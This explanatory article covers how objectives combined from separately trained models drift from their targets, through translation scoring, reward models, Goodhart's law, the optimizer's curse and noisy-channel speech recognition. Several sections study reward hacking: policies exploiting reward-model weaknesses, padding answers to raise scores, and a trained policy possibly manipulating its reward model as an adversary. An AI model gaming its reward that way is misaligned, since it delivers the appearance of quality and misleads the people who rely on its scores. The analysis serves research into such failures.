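# Objectives combined from separately trained models, and how they drift from their target

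## What a combined objective is made of

Many AI systems rank options or learn from their own outputs using a combined objective, a single number that engineers calculate from the outputs of several separately trained models. Training for a chatbot may add a helpfulness score to a safety score. A social media feed may multiply predicted clicks, replies and shares by fixed weights and add the results. Even when each model works well on its own, the combined objective can favor results the system's builders did not want.

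Machine translation provides an example small enough to check by hand. A good translation keeps the meaning of the original and reads naturally in the new language, so a system can score each candidate for faithfulness and fluency and choose the one with the highest sum. *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (Lim, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024) gives both scores for three German translations of "I issued you a refund of the book". It also gives ratings based on the errors that human annotators marked, where 25 means no errors. The model scores are log probabilities, so they are negative, and a score closer to zero is better.

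| German version | Faithfulness (model) | Fluency (model) | Sum | Faithfulness (human) | Fluency (human) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Ich gab Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches. | −10.81 | −56.0 | −66.8 | 23.0 | 25.0 | 48.0 |
| B: Ich habe Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches ausgestellt. | −6.13 | −64.0 | −70.1 | 24.3 | 24.7 | 49.0 |
| C: Ich stellte Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches aus. | −6.44 | −70.0 | −76.4 | 25.0 | 23.0 | 48.0 |

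Adding the model scores puts A first, so the system would print A, which has *gab* ("gave") where the English has "issued". Adding the human ratings instead puts B first by one point.

The target here is translation quality as readers judge it, and the human sum stands in for it. The components are two models. One estimates how probable the English sentence is given the German one, a figure that falls when the German has lost part of the meaning; the other estimates how probable the German sentence is as a piece of German. The combination rule is addition, and the weights, the multipliers on the components, are both 1. Working systems often add a penalty for something the components fail to discourage, such as very short output. Yu, Blunsom and colleagues (2016), in *The Neural Noisy Channel*, used a sum of this kind, which without its additional direct translation model reads:

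combined objective = w₁ · log p(source | translation) + w₂ · log p(translation) + w₃ · length

The weights were tuned on a small set of held-out examples. The last part is the optimiser, the procedure that searches for options that score highly on the combined objective. It may rank twenty candidates or run for thousands of training steps, and the more it searches, the greater the optimisation pressure.

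### Why builders keep the parts separate

A builder could train one model on overall quality and skip the addition. The main reason not to is data. A faithfulness model needs sentences paired with their translations, while a fluency model needs only text in the target language. Yu and colleagues mention Swahili and English: translations between the two are rare, but English text is abundant. Yee, Ng and colleagues (2019), in *Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation*, put language models trained on billions of words to this use and beat a single direct model by up to 3.2 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. (The direct models of 2019 were much weaker than today's.)

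Chatbot developers face a similar split between kinds of training data that are hard to combine. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses, one better than the other, and the safety model learned from 106,000 single responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

Developers can also improve each model separately. Yu and colleagues point out that a better language model can improve any system that contains one, and that no single model has to get everything right.

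Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) write in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that "No single signal captures everything one wants". For translation, Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) prove in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* that the best attainable accuracy never rises as the required naturalness rises, and that a perfectly accurate system will almost never be perfectly natural. They call a system perfectly natural if nobody could tell its output, taken as a whole, from text originally written in the target language. In their example, the German "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" could become "My teacher is nice", which is good English but drops the information that the teacher is a woman, or "My female teacher is nice", which keeps that information but sounds odd. The proof depends on their choice, which they defend openly, to define natural English independently of the source language.

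Data from real translations mostly show the same conflict between fluency and faithfulness. In *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, Griebel and Underwood (2026) found a negative correlation between the two across 130,486 paragraphs from 106 novels, for both human translators and Google Translate. The correlation was weaker and often not significant for TranslateGemma, a translation system built on a large language model, so the conflict may be milder in newer systems. In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) found that the popular metrics generally track faithfulness more closely than fluency, so a builder who relies on one existing metric will tend to favor faithfulness.

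*Llama 2* (2023) gives the same kind of reason for training two scoring models: helpfulness and safety sometimes conflict, and one model may struggle to judge both. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, tested this with 54 small models, some trained on helpfulness judgements, some on harmlessness judgements and some on both. Of the items that at least one specialist got right, the jointly trained models got only 57% right for helpfulness and 62% for harmlessness. This measure is demanding because it compares one model with the combined successes of two. On ordinary helpfulness tests, joint training reduced accuracy little or not at all (88.4% against 87.4% on the easy items of a test called AlpacaEval), and the large losses came on adversarial items. At this scale, the results support training separate models, but less broadly than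 the averages suggest.

### Probabilities, rewards and distance

A language model assigns a probability to each next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities. These products quickly become tiny, so engineers use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The natural logarithms of 0.5 and 0.1 are −0.69 and −2.30. They add up to −3.00, the logarithm of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Adding the two model scores in the translation table therefore multiplies two probabilities, and A's lead of 3.3 means that its product is about 28 times as large as B's. A weight of 2 on a log probability squares the probability. Each additional token adds a negative number, so a longer sentence scores lower even if it is idiomatic, which is one reason to include a length term.

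Helpfulness has no natural probability attached to it, so developers train a reward model, which gives a response a numerical score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual method. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and training fits scores r so that

P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of 1 predicts that 73% of judgements go to the higher-scoring response. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score would change no prediction. A score of 4 is therefore meaningful only relative to another response's score.

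A policy is a model viewed as a probability distribution over the responses it may give. Reinforcement learning repeatedly samples responses from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Each adjustment changes which responses the next round is likely to sample, so the optimiser does more than choose among existing responses.

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved in the process. Suppose that the starting model gives a worked answer with probability 0.99 and a bare guess with probability 0.01, and that after training each has probability 0.5. For each outcome, take the logarithm of the new probability over the old one, and average with the new probabilities:

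0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) ≈ 1.61

The result would be zero if the two distributions were the same. Swapping their roles gives 0.64, so the direction matters. Averaging under the new policy heavily penalizes making a rare response common. Developers commonly subtract this quantity, multiplied by a weight, from the reward.

### Drift and the hackable pair

Drift is the gap that opens when the combined objective rises and the target does not rise with it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supply a formal condition for it. Write J₁(π) for the average total reward of a policy π under a proxy, such as a combined objective, and J₂(π) for its average under the true reward, which is the target. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

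J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then looks like an improvement but makes the result worse. This happens in the translation system when π is "always print B" and π′ is "always print A".

A sum can have this property even if every component measures its own part exactly. In an example by Skalse and colleagues, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and it gets one point of reward for each clean room. The owner actually values the clean rooms at 1, 1.5 and 3.

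| Policy | Combined objective | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic and the bedroom | 2 | 2.5 |
| Clean only the kitchen | 1 | 3 |

The weights alone reverse the order, since every sensor works and every room is counted correctly. If the kitchen were worth 2 instead of 3, equal weights would still be wrong, but they would not reverse the order of any two policies. An error in the weights does harm only when it is large enough to change how policies rank.

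When all policies are allowed, including those that act at random, a non-constant proxy is safe for a non-constant target only if it ranks every policy exactly as the target does. Safe here means that the two never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. If they never do, some policy is best by both measures and some policy is worst by both, and choosing between these two with a biased coin can produce every value in between. For any third policy, one bias matches its value on the proxy and one matches its value on the target. If the two biases differed, a coin with a bias midway between them would beat the third policy on one measure and lose to it on the other, which contradicts the assumption. The biases must therefore be equal for every policy, so the two rankings are identical. With a finite set of policies, there are always safe proxies that differ from the target.

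This definition covers what could happen, including reversals that no training run would come across. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) treats it as canonical but notes how strict it is. Skalse and colleagues concede that a hackable pair is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and they cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising deliberately flawed proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

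### Where drift comes from

Drift has three sources: errors inside a component, a combination rule or weights that set the wrong trade-offs between components, and an optimiser that reaches options for which nobody has checked the components or how they are combined. Each source needs a different fix. The translation table contains examples of the first two.

Human raters found C more faithful than B, but the faithfulness model scores B above C, which is a component error. If the text is a contract and faithfulness counts three times as much as fluency, the human ratings put C first, with 98.0 against 97.6 for B. No positive weights on the model scores can reproduce this ranking, because B scores higher than C on both, so only a better faithfulness model would help.

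Each component ranks A and B in the same order as the raters do, but the sum ranks them wrongly. Reweighting works here, because B overtakes A once the faithfulness weight exceeds about 1.7 times the fluency weight. But the fault could be called either a bad weight or a bad component, because the fluency model separates A from B by 8 units where the raters saw a difference of 0.3 points out of 25. Part of that gap may come from B's one extra word, since Lim and colleagues list sensitivity to length among the reasons model scores and human ratings differ.

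The rule for combining scores sometimes matters more than the weights. If helpfulness and safety are each scored from 0 to 1, an equal-weight sum gives the same total to a fully helpful answer that seriously violates policy (1 + 0) and a fully safe but useless one (0 + 1). For GPT-5's safety training, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI multiplied the scores instead (*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, 2025), so both answers score 0 and a fully safe, half-helpful one scores 0.5. They report better safety on ambiguous requests and more helpfulness, but their comparison changed the whole safety-training method, so it doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) reports trying several combinations for a corporate assistant and settling on a threshold. A response that passes automatic checks is still penalized if its reward-model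 score is below the average for eight answers by a larger model to the same prompt.

The rule also includes any penalties, which can reduce performance on the target. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), a penalty on reasoning longer than 8,000 tokens cut accuracy on the benchmark CL-bench from 24.6 to 20.91. Median reasoning length fell to about 4,000 tokens, half the length at which the penalty began.

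Either kind of fault can go unnoticed until optimisation begins, because builders check components and weights on the outputs they have, and optimisation then moves towards outputs they have not seen. Liu and colleagues give this as a reason for the KL penalty, because a policy that moves too far from its starting model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, where training favoured an easy reward over correctness, the shortcuts had almost no probability before training, so samples from the starting model would hardly ever have contained them. Their probability rose sharply once they were rewarded.

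The problem can arise without a newly learned shortcut. Lim and colleagues found that model scores for faithfulness and fluency correlate at 0.63 to 0.69 across whole collections of translations. Among translations of the same sentence, however, one score usually falls as the other rises, and in simulations this conflict was sharper among the best-scoring tenth of candidates than among all of them. Flamich and colleagues similarly argue that accuracy and naturalness improve together in mediocre systems, but that near the best attainable performance, improving one worsens the other. A builder who tests on ordinary output will therefore see the two scores agree and may well conclude that their weights hardly matter, but they do matter for the candidates a strong system has to choose between.

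## Why the best-scoring option falls short of its score

An option can score highly because it is good or because the scoring model overrates it, and the winner of a large comparison has usually benefited from both. Its score therefore tends to overstate its value, even if the model's errors average zero. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote for decision analysts, who rank projects by estimated value, but the same thing happens whenever a system picks the highest of several imperfect scores.

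In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are each worth zero. Each estimate has a random error drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option and believes its estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

The choice does no harm in this example, because all three options are worth the same. When the options really differ, errors decide the choice less often and the disappointment shrinks. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give an expected disappointment of 0.54 when the true values lie 1 apart and 0.07 when they lie 3 apart. The original paper gave 0.22 for a spacing of 1 because of a simulation mistake. The curse is therefore worst among candidates of nearly equal value, and a strong system may well produce many of those.

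A larger search makes the shortfall bigger. Suppose that each option's target value and the model's error are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and that the score is their sum.

| Options compared | Winner's average score | Winner's average target value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

Target and error are interchangeable here, so on average each makes up half of any score. A longer search therefore still raises the target, but a builder who treats the score as the target will overestimate the gain by a factor of two.

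*The optimizer's curse* recommends a Bayesian adjustment that pulls each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and pulls noisier estimates more strongly. In the table, this means halving every score, which makes the forecast unbiased but leaves the same option on top. The adjustment can change the choice only if some scores are noisier than others, as is usual when a builder combines separately trained models.

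### Two components with unequal errors

Suppose the target is A + B, where A and B are independent qualities, each with a variance of 1. One model measures A with an error variance of 0.25, and another measures B with an error variance of 4. All errors are normal and independent, and the system picks the highest-scoring of 100 options.

| Weights on A and B | Winner's A | Winner's B | Target (A + B) |
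|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 and 0 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 4 and 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

With equal weights, the best-scoring option scores about 6.3 on average, and 4.0 of that is error in measuring B. Ignoring B gives a better result than giving it equal weight, even though B makes up half of the target.

Weights of 4 and 1 are the best available, and they come straight from the Bayesian adjustment. The variance of A's score is 1.25, of which 1 is real, so the best estimate of A is 1/1.25 = 0.8 times its score. For B the same calculation gives 1/5 = 0.2. Adding the two estimates gives 0.8 times one score plus 0.2 times the other, which ranks options exactly as weights of 4 and 1 do. In general, for independent normal qualities and errors,

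best weight = importance × variance of the quality / (variance of the quality + variance of the error).

Weights tuned for the best results therefore depend on both how reliable each component is and how important the quality it measures is. If B mattered twice as much as A, the formula would still give A twice the weight of B (0.8 and 0.4). Weights of 4 and 1 alone don't show whether the builder cares more about A or only measures it better. It is also a mistake to set equal weights because both qualities matter equally, which loses half a point of the target in this example.

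Tuning the weights also changes who benefits. Moving from equal weights to 4 and 1 raises the total but halves the winner's average B, so users who care mainly about B are worse off. The best weights change when someone improves a component.

Liu and colleagues point out that the same human annotator may be very reliable on some types of prompt and much less so on others. If a learned reward model inherits that unevenness, its error variance will differ between prompts, and a single fixed weight will be a compromise.

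### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

The optimiser's curse is closely related to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind the law. They analyse a single measure, but say that several measures used together behave similarly.

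The tables above show regressional failure, in which selecting for the target plus noise also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant write that this "cannot be avoided" when the measure is inexact. In the weighted sum, this effect accounts for the 4.0 points of error in the winner's score.

In an extremal failure, selection reaches options so unusual that the relationship between score and target no longer holds. Suppose a translation system's length term adds a bonus of 1 per word, which is about right for ordinary sentences. A wider search might find a translation that repeats its last phrase until it has added fifty words. Repetition is easy to predict, so each extra word might lower the log probability by only 0.1 while adding the full bonus, for a net gain of 45.

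Causal failure happens when an optimiser changes something that used to indicate quality without changing the quality itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to reward length. If that model supplies the helpfulness part of a weighted sum, training can raise the sum by padding answers with as little as one useless paragraph.

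An adversarial failure requires a second party with its own goals. If a social media feed weights predicted replies heavily, people who want a wide audience have a reason to write posts that provoke replies, whether or not readers are glad to have seen them. A policy in training could in principle be that second party. The models in *Scaling Laws* were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the paper's findings may not apply to models that can.

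Better weights help mainly with regressional failure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind to beat ("just use Bayes!") and compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. The weights of 0.8 and 0.2 above depend on error variances that a builder must estimate from ordinary outputs, and those estimates may be useless for a translation that ends in fifty repeated words.

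### When the objective leaves something out

The cleaning robot's objective had accurate components but the wrong weights. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies objectives that omit something people care about. In its model, the world has a fixed list of attributes, and people want more of each. The attributes share a limited resource, so once it runs out, more of one means less of another. The objective covers only some of the attributes, and the optimiser raises that objective as far as the resource allows.

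Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content feed with advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being as its four attributes. The target is the sum of all four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. They assume that the feed starts out high in diversity and well-being, so the illustration here starts with values of 1, 1, 7 and 7 and doesn't let any attribute fall below zero. One possible path follows.

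| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Combined objective | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Limit | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the objective and the target rise together, because the feed started with too little revenue and engagement quality. But over the last 0.1 increase in the objective, the target falls by nearly 2 points.

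The omitted attributes end at zero, their minimum, because as long as any of them is higher, the optimiser can lower it slightly and use the freed attention to increase revenue, which raises the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this for any continuous objective that rises with each attribute it includes. That covers every choice of positive weights, so retuning the weights on revenue and engagement quality would not keep diversity above zero.

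Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the damage has no limit. A state counts as acceptable if it reaches a chosen level of the target, which can be as low as we like. The theorem assumes that, whatever the level, moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or unacceptable (formally, the set of feasible acceptable states is compact). Some acceptable state then has the highest objective. Shifting a little from an omitted attribute to an included one raises the objective further, so the new state cannot be acceptable. An optimiser that pushes the objective as far as it can will therefore leave the acceptable states, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, where the compactness condition fails, some incomplete objective allows a path that keeps returning to an acceptable level.

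Diminishing returns are one way to meet the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it holds if each attribute adds separately to the target and to resource use, if every unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of the resource, and if the benefit per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

The result is only as strong as these assumptions, and changing the feed example shows how much each one matters:

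- If the designers add diversity to the objective, the limit is three attributes at 5.8 and a target of 17.3, which is better than the start. Well-being still falls to zero, but it can fall no further. Unlimited damage requires an attribute with a much lower floor.
- If attention limited the plain sum to 16, instead of limiting the squares, every way of sharing it out would give a target of 16. Optimising the wrong two attributes would then do no harm.
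- If the optimiser stopped partway, the target would be 20, the highest value possible. The theorem assumes that optimisation continues to the end.

In a real system, the assumption of a shared resource is perhaps the first to check. Some omitted qualities compete with the included ones, as diversity competes with revenue for space in a feed. Others may improve as a by-product, which the model cannot represent because every attribute in it uses up the resource.

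Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. If the optimiser holds every omitted attribute constant, any gain in a suitably chosen objective is an equal gain in the target. Alternatively, people can keep replacing the objective with one that covers the attributes that currently matter most, which works if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe both remedies as hard to implement, and holding an attribute constant is especially hard if nobody thought to list it.

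### Why the heaviest tail takes over

For noisy scores, the safe amount of searching depends on how often very large errors occur. With a normal distribution, an error above six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than one above three. With a heavy-tailed distribution, large errors become rarer much more slowly as their size increases. Under some power laws, errors of twice the size are only eight times rarer, whatever the starting size.

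Suppose target and error are both standard normal, as before, but a glitch also gives one option in a thousand 10 undeserved points. The chance that at least one of 100 options has the glitch is roughly 10%. If one does, it almost certainly wins, and its expected target value is only average. This possibility lowers the winner's expected target value from 1.8 to about 1.6.

Among 10,000 options, about ten will have the glitch, and the winner will be the best of those ten. Its expected target value is about 1.1, compared with 2.7 if the glitch did not exist. Searching a hundred times as many options has raised the winner's score and lowered its target value, which is drift in the full sense. With millions of options, many would have the glitch, and the search would begin to find good ones among them, so the target value would recover. With a heavy-tailed error it would not recover, because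 a larger search keeps finding larger errors.

If one component of a weighted sum has that glitch, then once the search is large enough, the winner always has it too, and the other components only help to choose among the options that share it. The component with the heaviest-tailed error therefore comes to dominate, even if its typical errors are small. Lowering its weight only delays the problem. Under the power law above, halving the weight means it takes roughly eight times as many options for errors of a given size to appear in the sum. Ordinary testing may also miss the glitch, since a builder who checks 300 outputs has only about a one-in-four chance of seeing one that affects one output in a thousand.

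El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyze a score equal to the target plus independent error. If both follow power laws, the result depends on which has the heavier tail. Among the top options, score and target become almost perfectly correlated if the target has the heavier tail, but negatively correlated if the error does. In one of their examples, the problem appears only at about the top one in four million options, so a heavy tail can go unnoticed under weaker selection.

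El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results also show that a builder can't judge how strictly to select on a score from its overall correlation with the target alone. With a correlation of 0.99 and normal errors, their approximation implies that the score stays informative until selection reaches roughly the top one in fifty billion. At the same correlation, if the errors follow a power law and the target is bounded, they suggest that selecting more strictly than the top 14% may already be counterproductive.

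There is limited evidence on whether real components have heavy-tailed errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested reward models and found results consistent with light tails, though they expect future reward sources could differ. They also prove that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that heavy tails can arise when a system changes the people who use it. They simulated a recommender whose builders underestimate how strongly past content shapes a user's preferences. Across 100,000 settings of the recommender, the builders' measure had a correlation of about 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. The setting that scored highest on the measure gave a true satisfaction of 986, while the setting that was best for the user gave 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the simulation suggestive but not compelling,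 which seems right for a model with one user and one adjustable number.

### When selection does no harm

According to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, if errors are independent, a builder can optimise as hard as possible when they have light tails but should limit optimisation when they have heavy tails. In the light-tailed case, the best-scoring option still falls short of its score, as in the first table, but the target keeps rising with more optimisation.

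Independence matters as much as light tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the error to depend on the target. If both are normal with an average of zero, then among high scores each extra point of score brings about

(V + c) / (V + E + 2c)

points of target, where V is the variance of the target, E is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. With V = E = 1 and c = 0 this gives the one half seen earlier. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the target keeps rising, whatever the covariance, as long as the target varies more than the error does.

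If the error varies more, that guarantee no longer holds. With V = 1, E = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula gives −0.25, so each extra point of score lowers the expected target by a quarter of a point, even without heavy tails. A negative covariance means the model tends to overrate bad options, as a reward model might if its training data contained few bad answers. Heavy tails combined with dependence can be worse still. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors, and harder selection makes the expected target fall without limit.

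Comparing only a few options gives some protection even when scores contain rare, large errors. A glitch that affects one option in a thousand appears in only about 1% of sets of ten. When errors are normally distributed, choosing from ten options still gains 1.1 points, compared with 1.8 for a hundred. The protection is weaker in reinforcement learning, where training can make a rare glitch frequent.

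The problem that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe disappears when the objective covers every attribute in the target. If the feed's objective included all four attributes, accurately measured and equally weighted, it would be the same as the target, and full optimisation would end at 5, 5, 5 and 5.

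## Multiplying separately trained language models

The translation system that printed A multiplied two probabilities, a method that engineers first used in speech recognition. Lafferty and Suhm, in *Cluster Expansions and Iterative Scaling for Maximum Entropy Language Models*, describe this method as decoding a noisy channel. A speaker turns an intended sentence into sound, and the recogniser has to infer the sentence from that sound.

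Write y for a candidate sentence and x for the recording. The recogniser should choose the y with the highest p(y | x), the probability of the sentence given the recording. Bayes' rule rewrites this as

p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x).

The recording is the same for every candidate, so the system can ignore p(x) when choosing between them. That leaves two models to train. The channel model, called the acoustic model in speech recognition, estimates p(x | y), the probability that someone saying y would produce this sound. The language model estimates p(y), the probability that someone would say y. "The sale ends on Friday" and "The sail ends on Friday" sound identical, so the acoustic model scores them equally and the system picks the one with the higher language model score.

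Lafferty and Suhm give the same rule for translation. An English-to-German system treats the English as a garbled version of a German sentence and looks for the German sentence that best explains it. This is why the faithfulness model in the earlier table predicted the English from the German, even though the system translates in the other direction.

In logarithms, the rule is log p(x | y) + log p(y). Bayes' rule fixes both weights at 1 and includes no length term or third model. Working systems usually use different weights and add both a length term and a third model.

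### Adding a direct model

The earlier formula for the neural system of Yu and colleagues left out its direct model, which estimates p(y | x) in one step. The full objective is

a · log p(y | x) + b · log p(x | y) + c · log p(y) + d · length.

The direct model also proposes candidates, because running the channel model on every possible next word would take too long. In the translation experiments it proposed 20 partial translations at a time, and the combined objective kept the best 10. The channel and language models therefore only scored candidates that the direct model already rated fairly highly, which limited the optimisation pressure on them.

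Yu and colleagues tested Chinese–English translation, using 184,000 sentence pairs and, for the language model, 4.3 million English sentences. They also tested inflection, where the system must produce the right form of a German word.

| Models combined | Translation (BLEU) | Nouns correct | Verbs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 23.33 | 87.68% | 94.83% |
| Direct and language | 23.33 | 90.31% | 94.83% |
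| Channel and language | 26.28 | 78.13% | 92.13% |
| All three | 26.44 | 90.94% | 97.15% |

All three models together did best on every task, but pairs of models were unreliable. The channel and language models together scored 3 points higher than the direct model on translation, but almost 10 points lower on nouns. The translation gain is partly due to a weak baseline, since the direct model works best when both languages have roughly the same word order, and Chinese and English often don't. A standard attention-based translator scored 25.27 by itself, and the combination of all three models scored 1.2 points higher than that.

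Human raters also compared headlines from the two kinds of system. They preferred the noisy-channel headline in 212 cases and the direct model's in 135, and had no preference in the other 294.

A channel model helps because a direct model generates text from left to right, and the words it has already generated may predict the next one so strongly that the input has little effect. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Pretraining the Noisy Channel Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, give the example of a booking assistant that has found one suitable hotel but begins its reply with "there is" and continues with "no", a common continuation. A channel model would give that reply a low score because a context with one matching hotel is unlikely given the reply. It also penalizes bland replies such as "Okay", which fits thousands of conversations and so makes any particular one improbable.

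A model can do this check even if it translates badly. In *Language Models not just for Pre-training*, Bhosale, Yee and colleagues (2020) raised German–English BLEU from 38.8 with a direct model to 39.7 by adding a language model, and to 40.5 by adding a channel model as well. Three direct models together reached only 39.5. They then shrank the channel model to about a hundredth of its size. On its own it scored just 10.0 BLEU on the development set, but the combination still scored 40.2, because the channel model only had to recognise output that had little to do with the input.

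### Exact models would gain nothing

If all three models were exact, adding the channel and language models with equal weights would never change the answer. Bayes' rule says that

log p(x | y) + log p(y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x).

With b = c and no length term, the combined objective becomes

(a + b) · log p(y | x) + b · log p(x).

The last term is the same for every candidate, and the first ranks candidates exactly as the direct model does. So any gain from combining models this way must come from errors, mainly in the component models. The direct model and the channel–language pair estimate the same quantity in different ways. If they make different mistakes, a candidate that one scores too highly will often get a poor score from the other. Some of the gain can also come from imperfect search, since a better-guided search may find candidates that the direct model's own search would have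 dropped.

With unequal weights, an extra (c − b) · log p(y) remains. If c is larger than b, exact models would favor common phrasing over what the source supports. The same applies to combining only a direct model with a language model, because p(y | x) already reflects how common y is, and adding log p(y) counts this twice. Yu and colleagues say that theory predicts the lack of any gain from this pair in translation.

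Multiplying the direct model by a language model did, however, gain 2.6 points on German nouns, and 0.9 BLEU in experiments by Bhosale and colleagues. The amount of training data may explain the gain on nouns. The direct model learned from about 2,400 examples, too few to show which word forms are common, while the language models for nouns learned from between 300,000 and 3.8 million. The language models for verbs had at most 54,000 examples, and adding them gained nothing. Counting the same information twice can evidently help when the direct model has learned it poorly.

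### Why the best weights differ from 1

Suppose two candidates have these log probabilities.

| Candidate | Channel | Language | Sum with equal weights | Sum with a language weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12 | −9 | −21 | −16.5 |
| B | −9 | −13 | −22 | −15.5 |

A scores higher than B when the weights are equal. Reducing the language weight from 1 to 0.5 puts B ahead, and the order changes at 0.75. The right weight depends on which model's scores overstate the evidence, which can happen for three common reasons.

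One is a false assumption of independence. A simple acoustic model cuts the recording into frames, perhaps one every 10 milliseconds, and multiplies their probabilities as if each frame were independent evidence. A vowel that lasts 100 milliseconds covers ten frames that sound much the same. If each frame favors B by 0.3, the total is B's lead of 3 in the table, or odds of 20 to 1. If the frames were exact copies, the real evidence would be a single 0.3, or odds of 1.35 to 1. The channel score would then need a weight of 0.1, and A's lead would grow from 1 to 3.7. Real frames are somewhere between copies and independent evidence, so the right correction is smaller. Engineers can apply it by lowering the channel weight or raising the language weight, since only the ratio affects the ranking.

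Newer recognisers still partly have this problem. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a common design, multiplies one probability per frame, although each probability can depend on the whole recording.

Miscalibration is another reason. A model may rank sentences well but be too confident, so that its log probabilities lie too far apart. If the language model in the table doubles every difference, a weight of 0.5 corrects this exactly. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate*, Zeineldeen, Zeyer and colleagues (2026) tested how much miscalibration a weight can correct by making one language model artificially more or less confident and retuning the weights each time. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, varied between 34 and 135, but the recogniser's word error rate stayed between 3.71% and 3.87%.

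The third reason is mismatched training data. A recogniser that learns p(y | x) directly also learns from its transcripts which sentences people tend to say, so it contains an internal language model. Suppose that it learned from audiobooks and a hospital wants to use it for medical notes. If the same words sound the same in both settings, Bayes' rule gives the correction

log p(y | x) + log p_medical(y) − log p_audiobook(y), up to a constant.

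The ideal weights are then 1, 1 and −1. The most common method, shallow fusion, leaves out the subtraction. *Merging the Knowledge of LLMs for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) defines the score as log p(y | x) plus the new language model's log probability multiplied by a weight that the engineer chooses. *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025), a survey, calls this "fundamentally a heuristic interpolation" that remains biased towards the old domain. A low weight on the language model may partly compensate for counting common phrases twice, but it can't remove the audiobook phrasing.

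Zeineldeen and colleagues measured how the subtraction affects a recogniser with a strong internal language model. Their fitted curves imply that halving the external model's perplexity cuts word errors by about 12% without the subtraction and 18% with it. These figures apply only to external models with a perplexity below about 100, above which a better external model made almost no difference. The internal model's perplexity was 110, so an external model probably has to predict text better than the internal one before its quality matters much.

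The same few multipliers make all three corrections. A language weight of 0.5 could reflect an overconfident language model, a strong internal language model or a good acoustic model, and we can't tell which from the weight alone.

### What the weighted score still means

Over a fixed list of candidates, changing only the language weight leaves the combined score a posterior probability, up to a constant, but under a different prior. With a weight of 0.5, the new prior is p(y)^0.5 rescaled to sum to 1, which is flatter than p(y). The language model's odds of A over B fall from 55:1 to 7.4:1.

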